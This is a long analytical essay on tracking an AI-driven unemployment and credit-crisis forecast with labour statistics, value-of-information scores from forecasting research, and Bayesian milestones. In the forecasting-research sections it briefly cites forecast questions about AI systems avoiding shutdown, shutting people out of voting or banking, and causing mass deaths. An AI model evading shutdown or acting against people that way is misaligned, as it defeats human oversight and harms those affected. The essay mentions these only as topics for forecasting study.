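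Employers across the economy laid off or dismissed 1% of workers in October, a rate Irwin describes as near historic lows. A 1% rate is about 1.6 million people a month. Another 50,000 AI layoffs a month would raise it only to 1.03%, which would still be published as 1.0%. The memo's average pace of about 350,000 more unemployed people a month would push it above 1.2%. National layoff data can therefore show that displacement on the memo's scale has not begun, but a smaller increase in layoffs would not show up in them.

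Studies that compare occupations can detect smaller effects. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young…*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a relative gap, so it doesn't show how many jobs disappeared. If two groups start with 100 jobs each, the gap is 19% whether the exposed group falls to 81 while the other stays at 100, or the exposed group stays at 100 while the other grows to 123. Another shock, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, could also produce such a gap if it hit the exposed jobs harder.

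The Banque de France (2026) reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. Hiring can fall for some time before the drop in headcount is noticeable. If an employer with 100 staff normally loses ten a year and hires ten, halving its hiring reduces the workforce by only 5% in the first year. The French result could therefore be an early sign of link 2. But interest rates also rose sharply in late 2022, and firms that depended on cheap borrowing may have cut their hiring for that reason.

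Canadian data suggest that something other than AI explains much of the decline in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which AI could hardly have caused directly. These results limit how large AI's effect could be, but AI could still have added to the decline in some occupations.

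Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In July 2026 he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. This contradicts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are still "stubbornly jagged". No occupation in the Labor Department's database has all its tasks handled by Claude, and people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes.

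McCrory's comparison is a good test of whether exposed workers are losing their jobs and staying unemployed, but a poor test of link 3. The memo's product manager would count as employed once she started driving for Uber, even though she had lost three-quarters of her pay. A graduate who never got a first office job might not count as an unemployed office worker.

Figures on how long people stay unemployed provide little evidence for link 3. In November, 28% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. But Berger points out that the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more has barely changed in a year. The share rose because fewer people were unemployed for a short time.

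### Links 4 and 5: total spending is still growing

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September. The memo forecasts a recession by the second quarter of 2027, after two consecutive quarters of shrinking output, so link 4 isn't late yet. For the forecast to hold, output would have to start falling in the first quarter of 2027.

ABC News reported that a boom in AI investment helped produce the 4.3% growth, and such a boom could hide weak household spending for a while. Only 2.1% of workers quit their jobs in October, slightly fewer than the month before. This may be a sign of worry, since people usually quit when they expect to find something better. Still, prices are rising 3.7% a year, so demand doesn't look too low.

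Link 5 is still untested because firms have not faced the general fall in sales that is supposed to make them automate faster. Link 7 is also untested because Congress has had no AI-driven unemployment crisis to respond to.

### Link 6: two ways for lenders to lose money on AI

The memo's credit crisis begins in April 2027, when Moody's downgrades $18 billion of software companies' debt, and the loans start to default in the third quarter. Until then, software share prices are an early, indirect sign of how worried lenders should be. ServiceNow's shares lost 38% of their value, about $59 billion, in the 14 trading days after its October report (Phillips, 2026, *ServiceNow Has Lost About $59 Billion in Value in 14 Trading Days*).

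Shareholders take such losses before lenders do, so even a dramatic fall in software shares does not by itself show that lenders will lose money. In the memo's main example, investors bought Zendesk for $10.2 billion in 2022, partly with a $5 billion loan. A 38% fall from that price would leave Zendesk worth $6.3 billion, still more than the loan. Its value would have to fall by 51% before it no longer covered the loan, and by about 72% before it covered only 58 cents on the dollar, the memo's price for the debt. However, Zendesk may have lost value since 2022, and a company can miss interest payments while it is still worth more than it owes.

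Official warnings about AI and credit mostly concern borrowing to fund AI, rather than the disruption that cascade forecasts describe. In late November 2026, the Bank of England said this borrowing was adding to risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

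Better AI makes loans to software companies riskier, because AI can take the borrowers' customers, but it generally makes loans to data centres safer, because those lenders lose money if AI earns too little to repay the debt. The Bank's warning is therefore not evidence for link 6 as the memo describes it.

Share prices can make the difference hard to see. According to 24/7 Wall St., the chip maker Marvell fell 13% and Google nearly as much on the day ServiceNow fell 26.5%. Chip shares as a group lost a quarter of their value over October and November, the same outlet reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month…* (2026). In the memo, by contrast, the companies that build AI's infrastructure keep doing well while the rest of the economy weakens.

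The two kinds of loss could still reinforce each other. If the same funds and insurers have lent to both software companies and data centres, losses on one set of loans could force them to sell the other. A forecaster should find out which lenders hold both kinds of loan, and how much money their investors can withdraw at short notice.

### Weaker coupling or longer lags?

Link 1 has advanced very fast, but the labour market has not weakened as the memo expected, and total spending keeps growing. A given improvement in AI may eventually displace fewer people than the memo assumes, or the same layoffs may come later. Both may be true, and current totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

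To see why, suppose AI improved steadily over the past 13 months, and firms' delays in responding to each improvement follow the exponential distribution used earlier for the deadline. If the improvements will eventually displace 2 million people and the average delay is two years, about 455,000 have lost their jobs so far. If they will eventually displace only 770,000 but the average delay is six months, the number so far is the same. Even if AI never improved again, about 1.5 million more layoffs would follow in the first case and about 315,000 in the second.

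Firms that adopted AI early offer the best way to tell long lags from weak coupling. If lags are the explanation, these firms should already be cutting staff much faster than similar firms that adopted later. If coupling is weak, even firms with years of experience will still need most of their people. The French data fit longer lags, because hiring normally falls before headcount does. McCrory's finding that no occupation is fully automated fits weaker coupling, at least with the AI available in mid-2026. Both probably contribute, but the jump in the Remote Labor Index since mid-2026 is too recent to show how much of the weak coupling will last.

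Either explanation makes the memo's deadline harder to meet. Unemployment would have to rise by an average of 0.33 percentage points a month, starting immediately, to get from 4.0% to 10.2% by June 2028. The average was 0.23 points a month during the rise that accompanied the 2008 financial crisis. A later section covers how much a missed milestone should lower an estimate.

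## Forecasting research: which questions change people's estimates

Someone following the 2028 scenario could track dozens of statistics, from job openings to software share prices, but most would hardly change a careful estimate of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, has developed a way to measure in advance how much the answer to a question would change an estimate. It first applied the measure to the risk of human extinction from AI, and a recent survey of economists allows a similar calculation for unemployment.

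### Value of information

Value of information is how much a forecaster expects the answer to a question to change an estimate of the final outcome. It depends on how likely each answer is and how far each would move the estimate. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, calculate it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If a forecaster's probability moves from p to q, the divergence is

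D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Let U be the final outcome and C a "yes" to the short-term question. The value of information (VOI) is the average divergence over the two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

A question has the highest possible VOI if its answer would settle U completely. That maximum is the entropy of the forecaster's current probability p, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Dividing a question's VOI by the maximum gives its "percentage of maximum", which can be compared across forecasters who start from very different probabilities.

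Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to a severe recession by mid-2028 caused mainly by AI layoffs. She thinks there is a 20% chance that unemployment will be above 5% in June 2027, and she would raise her recession estimate to 30% if it is. To be consistent, she must lower the estimate to 5% if unemployment is at or below 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The divergences are 0.154 for "yes" and 0.017 for "no", so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.154 + 0.8 × 0.017 = 0.044. This is about 14% of 0.325, the maximum VOI for a 10% estimate.

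| Invented question | Chance of "yes" | Estimate if "yes" | Estimate if "no" | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 5% in June 2027 | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| Unemployment above 8% in March 2027 | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| An AI agent passes a new coding test by March 2027 | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.2% |

Unemployment above 8% in March would shock the reader, but she is almost certain it won't happen, and learning that it didn't would barely change her estimate. The coding test could easily go either way, but neither result would change her estimate much.

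An unlikely event can still score well if the final outcome is also very unlikely. One forecaster in the study gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of voting, travel or their own bank accounts by 2030, and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. Scenarios that include this event therefore made up half of the forecaster's probability of extinction (0.5% × 10% is 0.05%), and the question scored 25%. In the table, by contrast, scenarios with unemployment above 8% in March make up less than 1% of the reader's probability of a recession.

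### The conditional trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and then for plausible earlier events that would change their estimate a lot. They used the answers to write 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Eight skilled forecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets.

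Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40). Both averages were low, at 1.2% of the maximum for the interview questions and about 0.13% for the popular ones. Two popular questions, about AI-made films and language models playing chess, scored 0.00%.

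The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the 13 they compared for doing well in the first round, but chose the platform questions for their popularity. One forecaster's answer also had a large effect on the result. The question about AI systems shutting people out of voting and banking had the highest average score for 2030, at 3.55%, but the average would have been about 0.5% without the forecaster who rated it at 25%. Removing that answer would reduce the overall ratio from nine to about six.

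The best question across all dates scored 6.34%. It was whether, by 2050, AI systems would kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. The forecasters gave this a 6% chance and, if it happened, would raise their estimates of extinction risk 23-fold on average.

A score of 6.34% is better than it sounds, because a score of 100% means learning the final answer. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a question near the low end of the 5% to 10% range. A person who puts the risk at 25% sees a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%, which is a bigger change than news events usually cause. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate rises to 29.7%.

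A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, also rated the shortlisted questions. In their ratings, questions for 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. The question they rated highest, whether there would still be no well-aligned AGI in 2070, scored 14.71%. Questions about events closer to the outcome tend to be more informative, but they are answered later, leaving less time to act. This trade-off should be less severe for a forecast of a crisis in mid-2028, since much of the chain would have to be visible by the end of 2027.

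People also struggled to guess which questions others would find informative. To save the experts' time, McCaslin and colleagues had five people who knew the experts' views well choose questions for them. The experts' own ratings of the 2030 questions were very different from those guesses. Their second-highest rating went to a question about AI buying goods and services autonomously, which had been picked at random from the bottom half. Someone who wants to change a sceptic's mind about the 2028 scenario should therefore ask the sceptic what would change it.

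The study's small sample makes its ranking of questions unreliable, and no difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. Extinction by 2100 is also unusually hard to forecast. The superforecasters' average estimate was only 0.25%, and people have little practice in deciding whether an event should raise such a low estimate to 0.3% or 0.5%. Most importantly, the scores are based on how much people said they would change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do.

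### Two camps that stayed apart

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out why informed people disagreed so much about AI risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

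At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic put it at 0.1%. Eight weeks later, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. One of the best short-term questions was about tests of AI autonomy by METR, then called ARC Evals, including whether a system could avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

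The Institute considered four explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was a poor explanation, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the years before 2030 explained little, as the 5% figure suggests. Longer-term expectations mattered more. The two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. On a question about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the other side's was 40%. That question changed both the period and the outcome, so it is unclear which change brought the answers closer.

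The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. A cascade forecast is such an argument, so two readers could agree on every current statistic and still disagree about the 2028 scenario because one distrusts long chains of reasoning.

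Some of the most informative questions were about other people's opinions. Participants on both sides said they would change their estimates considerably if their peers did. That is reasonable if the peers have learned something new, but a change in peers' opinions is a poor test of a forecast, because everyone in a group can end up waiting for the others to revise their estimates first.

People may also disagree about whether an event should raise or lower an estimate. In the conditional trees study, experts said the risk of extinction would be 1.9 times as high if AI systems shut many people out of voting or banking. But the worried participants in the debate project, many of whom were the same people, said a series of deadly AI incidents would lower their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute explained in a reply to a reader that these participants mostly expected such incidents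 to make society take the danger seriously. Likewise, a sharp rise in unemployment in 2027 could support link 3 of the 2028 scenario but weaken link 7 by alarming Congress.

### What economists disagree about

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person forecast the economy in general, then made conditional forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms freelance programmers, paralegals and clerical workers, and matches the cost and reliability of people today. The economists gave this scenario, which is a strong version of link 1, a 14% chance on average.

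| Economists' median forecast for 2030 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | 2028 scenario, by mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 6.0% | 10.2% |
| Labour's share of national income | 55% | 52% | 46% |
| Annual GDP growth over five years | 2.0% | 3.3% | Recession from 2027 |
| Work hours that use generative AI | 8.0% | 24.2% | Not stated |

The economists forecast that rapid progress would triple the use of AI at work but raise unemployment by only one percentage point. They evidently expect firms to adopt capable AI, which is half of link 2, but doubt that adoption would lead to mass unemployment. Even for 2050, their median forecast for labour's share under rapid progress is 45%, close to the level the 2028 memo gives for 2028.

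The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, so a forecaster who watches only that rate could miss them. The economists expected the share of adults in the labour force in 2030 to be 2.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, a difference of about 6 million people.

Karger and colleagues then calculated how much of the uncertainty about the economy came from uncertainty about AI. Learning whether the rapid scenario had happened would remove only 3.7% of the variance in the economists' combined forecast of unemployment in 2030, reducing the standard deviation from 2.53 percentage points to about 2.49. Another 81% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about unemployment at a given level of AI, and 15% came from disagreement between economists about unemployment at that level. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress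 contributed 0.2%.

This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about the future of AI, not about its economics. It also suggests that news about AI capabilities would do little to settle the argument over the 2028 scenario, at least among economists. Evidence on what happens to workers and spending after firms adopt AI should do more. This is compatible with the earlier example of two possible worlds, even though the quality of AI was the most valuable thing to learn there. "Excellent" AI in that example meant AI that could replace office workers in practice, which no capability test can establish by itself.

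The 3.7% figure probably understates how much AI progress matters for an extreme outcome, because most of the variance comes from ordinary changes in unemployment, such as whether it is 4% or 6%. In an invented example, rapid progress has a 14% chance of happening, and the chance of unemployment above 10% is 15% with it and 3% without it. The question of whether rapid progress will happen then scores about 7% of the maximum for forecasting unemployment above 10%. A forecaster should therefore calculate a question's value for the exact outcome of interest.

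Respondents may also have interpreted the same scenario differently. Some who chose "rapid" could have imagined AI far more advanced than the scenario described, and the calculation would then count a disagreement about technology as one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small because the written explanations suggested that people read the scenarios in similar ways. They also acknowledge that charts of past data in the survey may have kept forecasts close to historical levels. Since they asked about 2030, a crisis that peaked in 2028 and then faded would only partly appear in the answers.

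The AI professionals were more pessimistic than the economists about the long run. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2050 under rapid progress was 8%, which is still below the memo's figure for 2028. Few people in any group seem to have treated the memo's outcome as their central case, even when told to assume very capable AI.

Forecasting platforms can supply some of the probabilities a reader needs to repeat these calculations. Metaculus, for example, runs a tournament on labour automation and combines many people's forecasts. The combined forecast gives the chance of each answer to a question, but the reader still has to estimate how much each answer would change the probability of a crisis.

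### Do people update as they said they would?

Nobody yet knows whether the participants in the conditional trees study will change their estimates as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that researchers could check this once questions begin to resolve in 2030. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, eight experts and ten superforecasters made forecasts conditional on hypothetical AI results, so it also recorded what people expected to think.

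Seven of the superforecasters gave a new probability of extinction in early 2024, several months after the main survey and before any of the questions had resolved. Five had not changed their estimates, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. Both increases were about fourfold, larger than the changes the forecasters had said most of the individual questions would cause. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or thinking through detailed scenarios, might explain the increases. The second possibility fits Tetlock's finding that imagining several futures inflates the probabilities people give them.

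In the debate project, too, much of the change in estimates came from events outside the project. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. People may therefore change their minds because of events that nobody thought to include in the list of questions.

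The best source on how experts change their minds over time is the panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's 339 experts make new forecasts every month. In spring 2026 its organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026).

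Of the 264 people who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast. One point on this scale is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so many of those people could still have changed their views substantially. Another 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point, although all of them had lived through the same nine months of AI progress. Without a record of what each person had expected to see, we can't tell who moved too much or too little.

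Beliefs about AI progress seem to have changed faster than beliefs about its economic effects. Panel members who answered in February 2026 gave rapid AI progress a higher probability than respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were almost the same. Because the samples were different, the comparison does not show that individuals changed their minds about AI progress but not about the economy. It is consistent with the finding that economists see only a weak connection between the two.

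Resolved questions may not reveal whom to trust either. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity, and the two groups disagreed widely about the largest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions resolved by mid-2025. These results therefore gave little reason to prefer one group's long-range forecasts to the other's.

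The 2028 scenario allows a much quicker test of whether people update as they said they would. Readers can write down today how their estimate would change if unemployment were 5% in June 2027. That summer they can check whether they updated as they said, and a year later they can compare the estimate with the outcome.

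## Writing milestones that can change an estimate

A milestone is a dated, measurable statement about one link, with a named source for checking it. The 2028 memo includes several dated figures, but Citrini and Shah did not say how much a reader should change an estimate if a figure proved wrong. Readers can work that out with Bayes' rule, as long as they record two probabilities before the outcome is known.

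### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a forecast is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the forecast is right, divided by its probability if the forecast is wrong.

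The memo stated that job openings would fall below 5.5 million by October 2026. Suppose that in February a reader gave the cascade a 10% chance, and thought openings had a 50% chance of falling that far if the cascade was coming and a 3% chance if it was not (all three numbers are invented). A hit would have multiplied her odds by 50/3, or 16.7, and raised her estimate to about 65%. Openings were 7.7 million, so she should instead multiply her odds by 50/97, or 0.52, which lowers her estimate to about 5.4%.

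A hit would have changed her estimate much more than the miss did, but she gave it only a 7.7% chance (10% × 50% + 90% × 3%). The value of information, described in the previous section, depends on both the size of each possible change and its probability.

The effect of a hit depends mostly on the 3%, and the effect of a miss on the 50%. If the 3% should have been 10%, a hit would have raised her estimate to only 36%, while a miss would have lowered it to 5.8%, almost the same as with 3%. If the 50% should have been 90%, the miss would have lowered her estimate to 1.1%. So people who disagree about how much the October figure counts against the scenario are disagreeing about how likely a hit was under the scenario.

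The statement "a large firm announces AI layoffs" might have a 99% chance of coming true if the cascade is coming and a 95% chance if it is not, again with invented numbers. The likelihood ratio is 1.04, so an announcement would raise a 10% estimate only to 10.4%. A year without any such announcement would lower the estimate from 10% to 2.2%, but hardly anyone expects that.

News reports about layoffs are mostly evidence of this weak kind. American employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to the monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, and 142,393 over the first 11 months of the year (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The 11-month figure averages about 13,000 a month, less than 1%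 of the 1.77 million layoffs that Haver Analytics reports for June. Announced cuts for all reasons over those 11 months were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

A firm may not do what it announces, or may do it for reasons other than those it gives. Procter & Gamble's plan to cut 20% to 30% of its supply-chain staff through automation runs until 2030, so it could still change. An employer might also blame AI for cuts caused by poor sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) found that labour data did not support many of the explanations employers gave.

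### Drafting a milestone

The memo's figures for 2026 show what can go wrong at each step.

1. Choose one link. Job openings are mainly evidence about link 2. A statement such as "AI weakens the economy" covers links 2 to 5 at once, so a miss would not show which of them had failed.

2. Ask what rival explanations predict. Real wages fell in 2026, as the memo forecast, but higher energy prices could have had that effect without any AI. Layoffs can mislead too. In March 2026 they rose in information and in professional and business services, but so did hiring, as Gould (2026), in *Economic Indicators JOLTS analysis*, pointed out. A milestone based on layoffs alone would have counted people changing jobs as people losing them.

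3. Set the number, the date, the source and a revision rule. The memo gave two numbers for October 2026, and they conflict: openings below 5.5 million, and a 15% fall in a year. Wiseman (2025), in *The low-hire, low-fire economy crawls along with job openings unchanged*, reported 7.67 million openings for October 2025, and a month later Calculated Risk (2026) gave a revised figure of 7.45 million. A 15% fall from either would have left more than 6.3 million, so a result of 6 million would have been both a hit and a miss.

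4. Write down both probabilities before the data arrive. Past data help with the probability of a hit without a cascade. Openings had stayed between 7.1 and 8.0 million for 18 months, according to Angry Bear's *November JOLTS report consistent with a weak, but sideways rather than negative* (2026), so a fall below 5.5 million would probably have required a recession. If an ordinary recession had a 12% chance, and one in four such recessions would push openings that low, the answer is 3%.

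5. State what a miss will change. It could lower the probability of the whole scenario, of one link, or only of the date.

Data revisions can change whether a milestone has been met. In the jobs report for November 2026, the Labor Department cut September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000, as Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows. A milestone of "fewer than 50,000 new jobs in September" would have been met only after that revision. A forecaster can prevent such reversals by naming the release that counts, or make them less likely by setting a threshold far outside the usual range of revisions.

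A milestone also needs a fallback in case the data never appear. KPMG's *More job openings appeared in October* (2025) could not calculate the ratio of openings to unemployed people for October 2025 because the government had not collected the household data. The memo's forecast for a year later used the same ratio. A simple fallback rule, such as using the next month with complete data, would be enough.

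The fourth step matters because people can fit almost any result to what they already believe. After the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November, the economist Carl Weinberg called the report "awesomely strong", reasoning that nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one, so firms couldn't add many. Rainey reports that other analysts were alarmed. Either view may be right, but neither tests a forecast unless the analyst recorded it before the report came out.

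For the fifth step, it helps to divide "no cascade" into more than one possibility. Suppose the reader who gave the 2028 scenario 10% also gave 30% to slow harm over 5 to 15 years and 60% to no AI crisis. She thought openings had a 4% chance of falling below 5.5 million with slow harm and a 2.5% chance with no crisis, which average to the 3% used above. The miss lowers the fast cascade from 10% to 5.4% and raises slow harm from 30% to 31% and no crisis from 60% to 63%. She has learned something about the timing of harm, but very little about whether AI will eventually hurt office workers.

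### Testing the connections between links

Every link could occur without speeding up the next, so acceleration should have its own milestones. The memo's figures quantify one of these connections, with each 1% fall in white-collar employment reducing discretionary spending by 1.5% to 2% after two or three quarters.

If that is right, discretionary spending should fall by 6 to 8 percentage points more in a city that loses 5% of its office jobs than in one that loses 1%, within about three quarters. A forecaster can test this by ranking states now by their share of office jobs, then following employment by industry in each and comparing sales tax receipts, which the Census Bureau publishes every quarter. Receipts need adjusting when a state changes its tax rate. Fixing the ranking in advance prevents anyone from choosing the states that turn out to fit.

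Falling share prices could produce a similar pattern, since many people in Seattle and San Francisco own technology shares. If so, spending should weaken soon after the shares fall, including among people whose employers are still hiring. If spending falls no more in the worst-hit states than elsewhere, lost wages are probably not driving the downturn, but nationwide fear might still be driving it.

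To show that the process is accelerating, a forecaster needs evidence that later rounds come sooner or are larger relative to the rounds before them. Evidence that one link leads to the next is not enough. If spending first weakens nine months after the layoffs, a 30% speed-up means the next delay should be about six months. To assess size, a forecaster could compare office layoffs in a region with later job losses in its shops and restaurants. If 10,000 office layoffs lead to 3,000 further losses in 2027, and another 10,000 lead to 5,000 in 2028, the connection has become stronger. A rise in total layoffs would not show this, because better AI could cause it without any feedback from weak sales.

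### How milestones mislead

An ordinary recession can cross many of the same thresholds as a cascade. In the memo, weekly claims for unemployment benefits reach 487,000 in the third quarter of 2027. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) reports that the four-week average was 194,000 in late November 2026 and that its highest point since the start of 2022 was about 251,000. A rise to 400,000 would be alarming, but the average also passed 400,000 in the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

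Suppose a reader assigns a 10% probability to an AI cascade, 20% to an ordinary recession and 70% to neither. Jobless claims have a 70% chance of reaching 400,000 in the cascade, a 50% chance in the ordinary recession and almost no chance if neither happens. If claims reach 400,000, the probability of a cascade rises from 10% to 41%, but the probability of an ordinary recession also rises, from 20% to 59%.

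The milestone distinguishes a cascade from an ordinary recession much better if it includes a condition about who loses work. In 2008 builders and factories cut jobs fastest, whereas in the memo office workers suffer first and construction holds up. If office industries had an 80% chance of losing the larger share of their jobs in a cascade and a 10% chance in an ordinary recession, meeting both conditions would raise the probability of a cascade to 85%.

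Several milestones can also measure the same thing. For late 2026 the memo forecast fewer job openings, more unemployed people per opening and fewer job ads on Indeed, all of which mainly reflect employers' demand for workers. Suppose each milestone had a 50% chance of being met with the cascade and a 10% chance without it, so that each hit had a likelihood ratio of 5. Treating three hits as independent would raise a 10% estimate to 93%. If the three hits are one fact measured three times, the estimate should rise only to 36%. Critics can make the same mistake by treating three misses as independent and cutting the estimate from 10% to 1.9%, when the evidence supports a cut only to 5.8%.

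The remedy is to condition each milestone on the ones already settled. Once openings have fallen below 5.5 million, a high ratio of unemployed people to openings is likely with or without a cascade. If its probability is 80% with a cascade and 70% without one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.14. Combining data is usually more useful when they come from separate surveys. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) describes a report in which the job count and the unemployment rate both fell, and which economists found hard to reconcile with other indicators. The combination showed that neither number merely duplicated the other.

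Postponing a milestone's deadline hides the miss. Suppose a defender of the scenario postpones the fall in job openings to October 2027 and then to October 2028, and the same 50% and 3% apply to each date. After three misses, the reader's estimate should have fallen from 10% to 5.4%, then 2.9%, then 1.5%. A reader who treats every new date as a fresh start is still at 10%. A defender can make a later forecast, but it needs its own probability, and the earlier forecast has to count as a miss.

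Excuses are harder to judge because some are true. Citrini Research used a delay of two or three quarters to explain why the hard data would confirm the damage late, which is plausible because many people have savings. But if nobody fixes when the delay starts and ends, a defender can explain away good spending figures in any quarter by claiming that spending will fall in the next. A fair version would be that if office layoffs pass a stated threshold in the first quarter of 2027, spending has to fall by the fourth quarter.

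The memo has a recession under way by the second quarter of 2027, which also limits how long savings can explain the absence of a downturn. Savings can delay a fall in spending but not the layoffs themselves. ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026) reported that weekly claims fell in late November to their lowest since 1969. Severance pay can delay some claims, but a large wave of layoffs would probably show up in the claims data before long.

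Sceptics can also explain away new evidence. Someone who attributed technology companies' AI layoffs to earlier over-hiring can say the same about any later layoff. But in November, the employers citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer products. Sceptics should write down now which industries would have to cut staff, and by how much, for them to accept that AI was the cause.

### Milestones for 2027 and 2028

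In the table below, a "hit" is the result the cascade predicts. "Office industries" are information, finance, and professional and technical services, a narrower group than "professional and business services". The thresholds are proposals. Readers can add their own two probabilities for each, preferably before 8 January 2027, when the Labor Department publishes the December jobs report. If a figure is later revised, the first published one counts.

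The threshold for AI use is the level that use would reach if the odds of using AI in a given work hour doubled in a year. The measure for link 3 misses people who have taken badly paid jobs. The Labor Department's survey of displaced workers records their old and new pay, but it runs every two years, and the results of the January 2028 survey will probably arrive after the scenario's deadline. The $1.14 threshold for link 5 comes from the section on economic models.

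For link 6, lending funds that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission publish a value for each loan every quarter. In the memo, the funds' managers lower these values slowly, from 100 cents on the dollar to 92 and then 85, while comparable public companies trade as if the loans were worth 50. A threshold of 85 cents allows for that delay.

The tests of link 5, link 7, and the connection between layoffs and spending apply only if an earlier event happens. If it doesn't, they are void and should not count as misses.

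| Link | Milestone | Latest value | If it hits | If it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Adoption | AI is used in at least 10% of work hours in August 2027 (Harvard's tracker) | 5.3% in August 2026 | Firms are adopting AI quickly, though they may not be cutting staff | Rapid adoption is late, unless agents are working where surveys of employees can't detect them |
| 2. Staff cuts | The four-week average of jobless claims reaches 400,000 by the end of September 2027, and since November 2026 office industries have lost a larger share of their jobs than construction and manufacturing (Labor Department) | 194,000 claims in late November 2026 | Strong evidence for link 2, because ordinary recessions rarely hit office industries hardest | If claims rise but other industries lose more, suspect an ordinary recession; if claims stay low, the timetable has failed |
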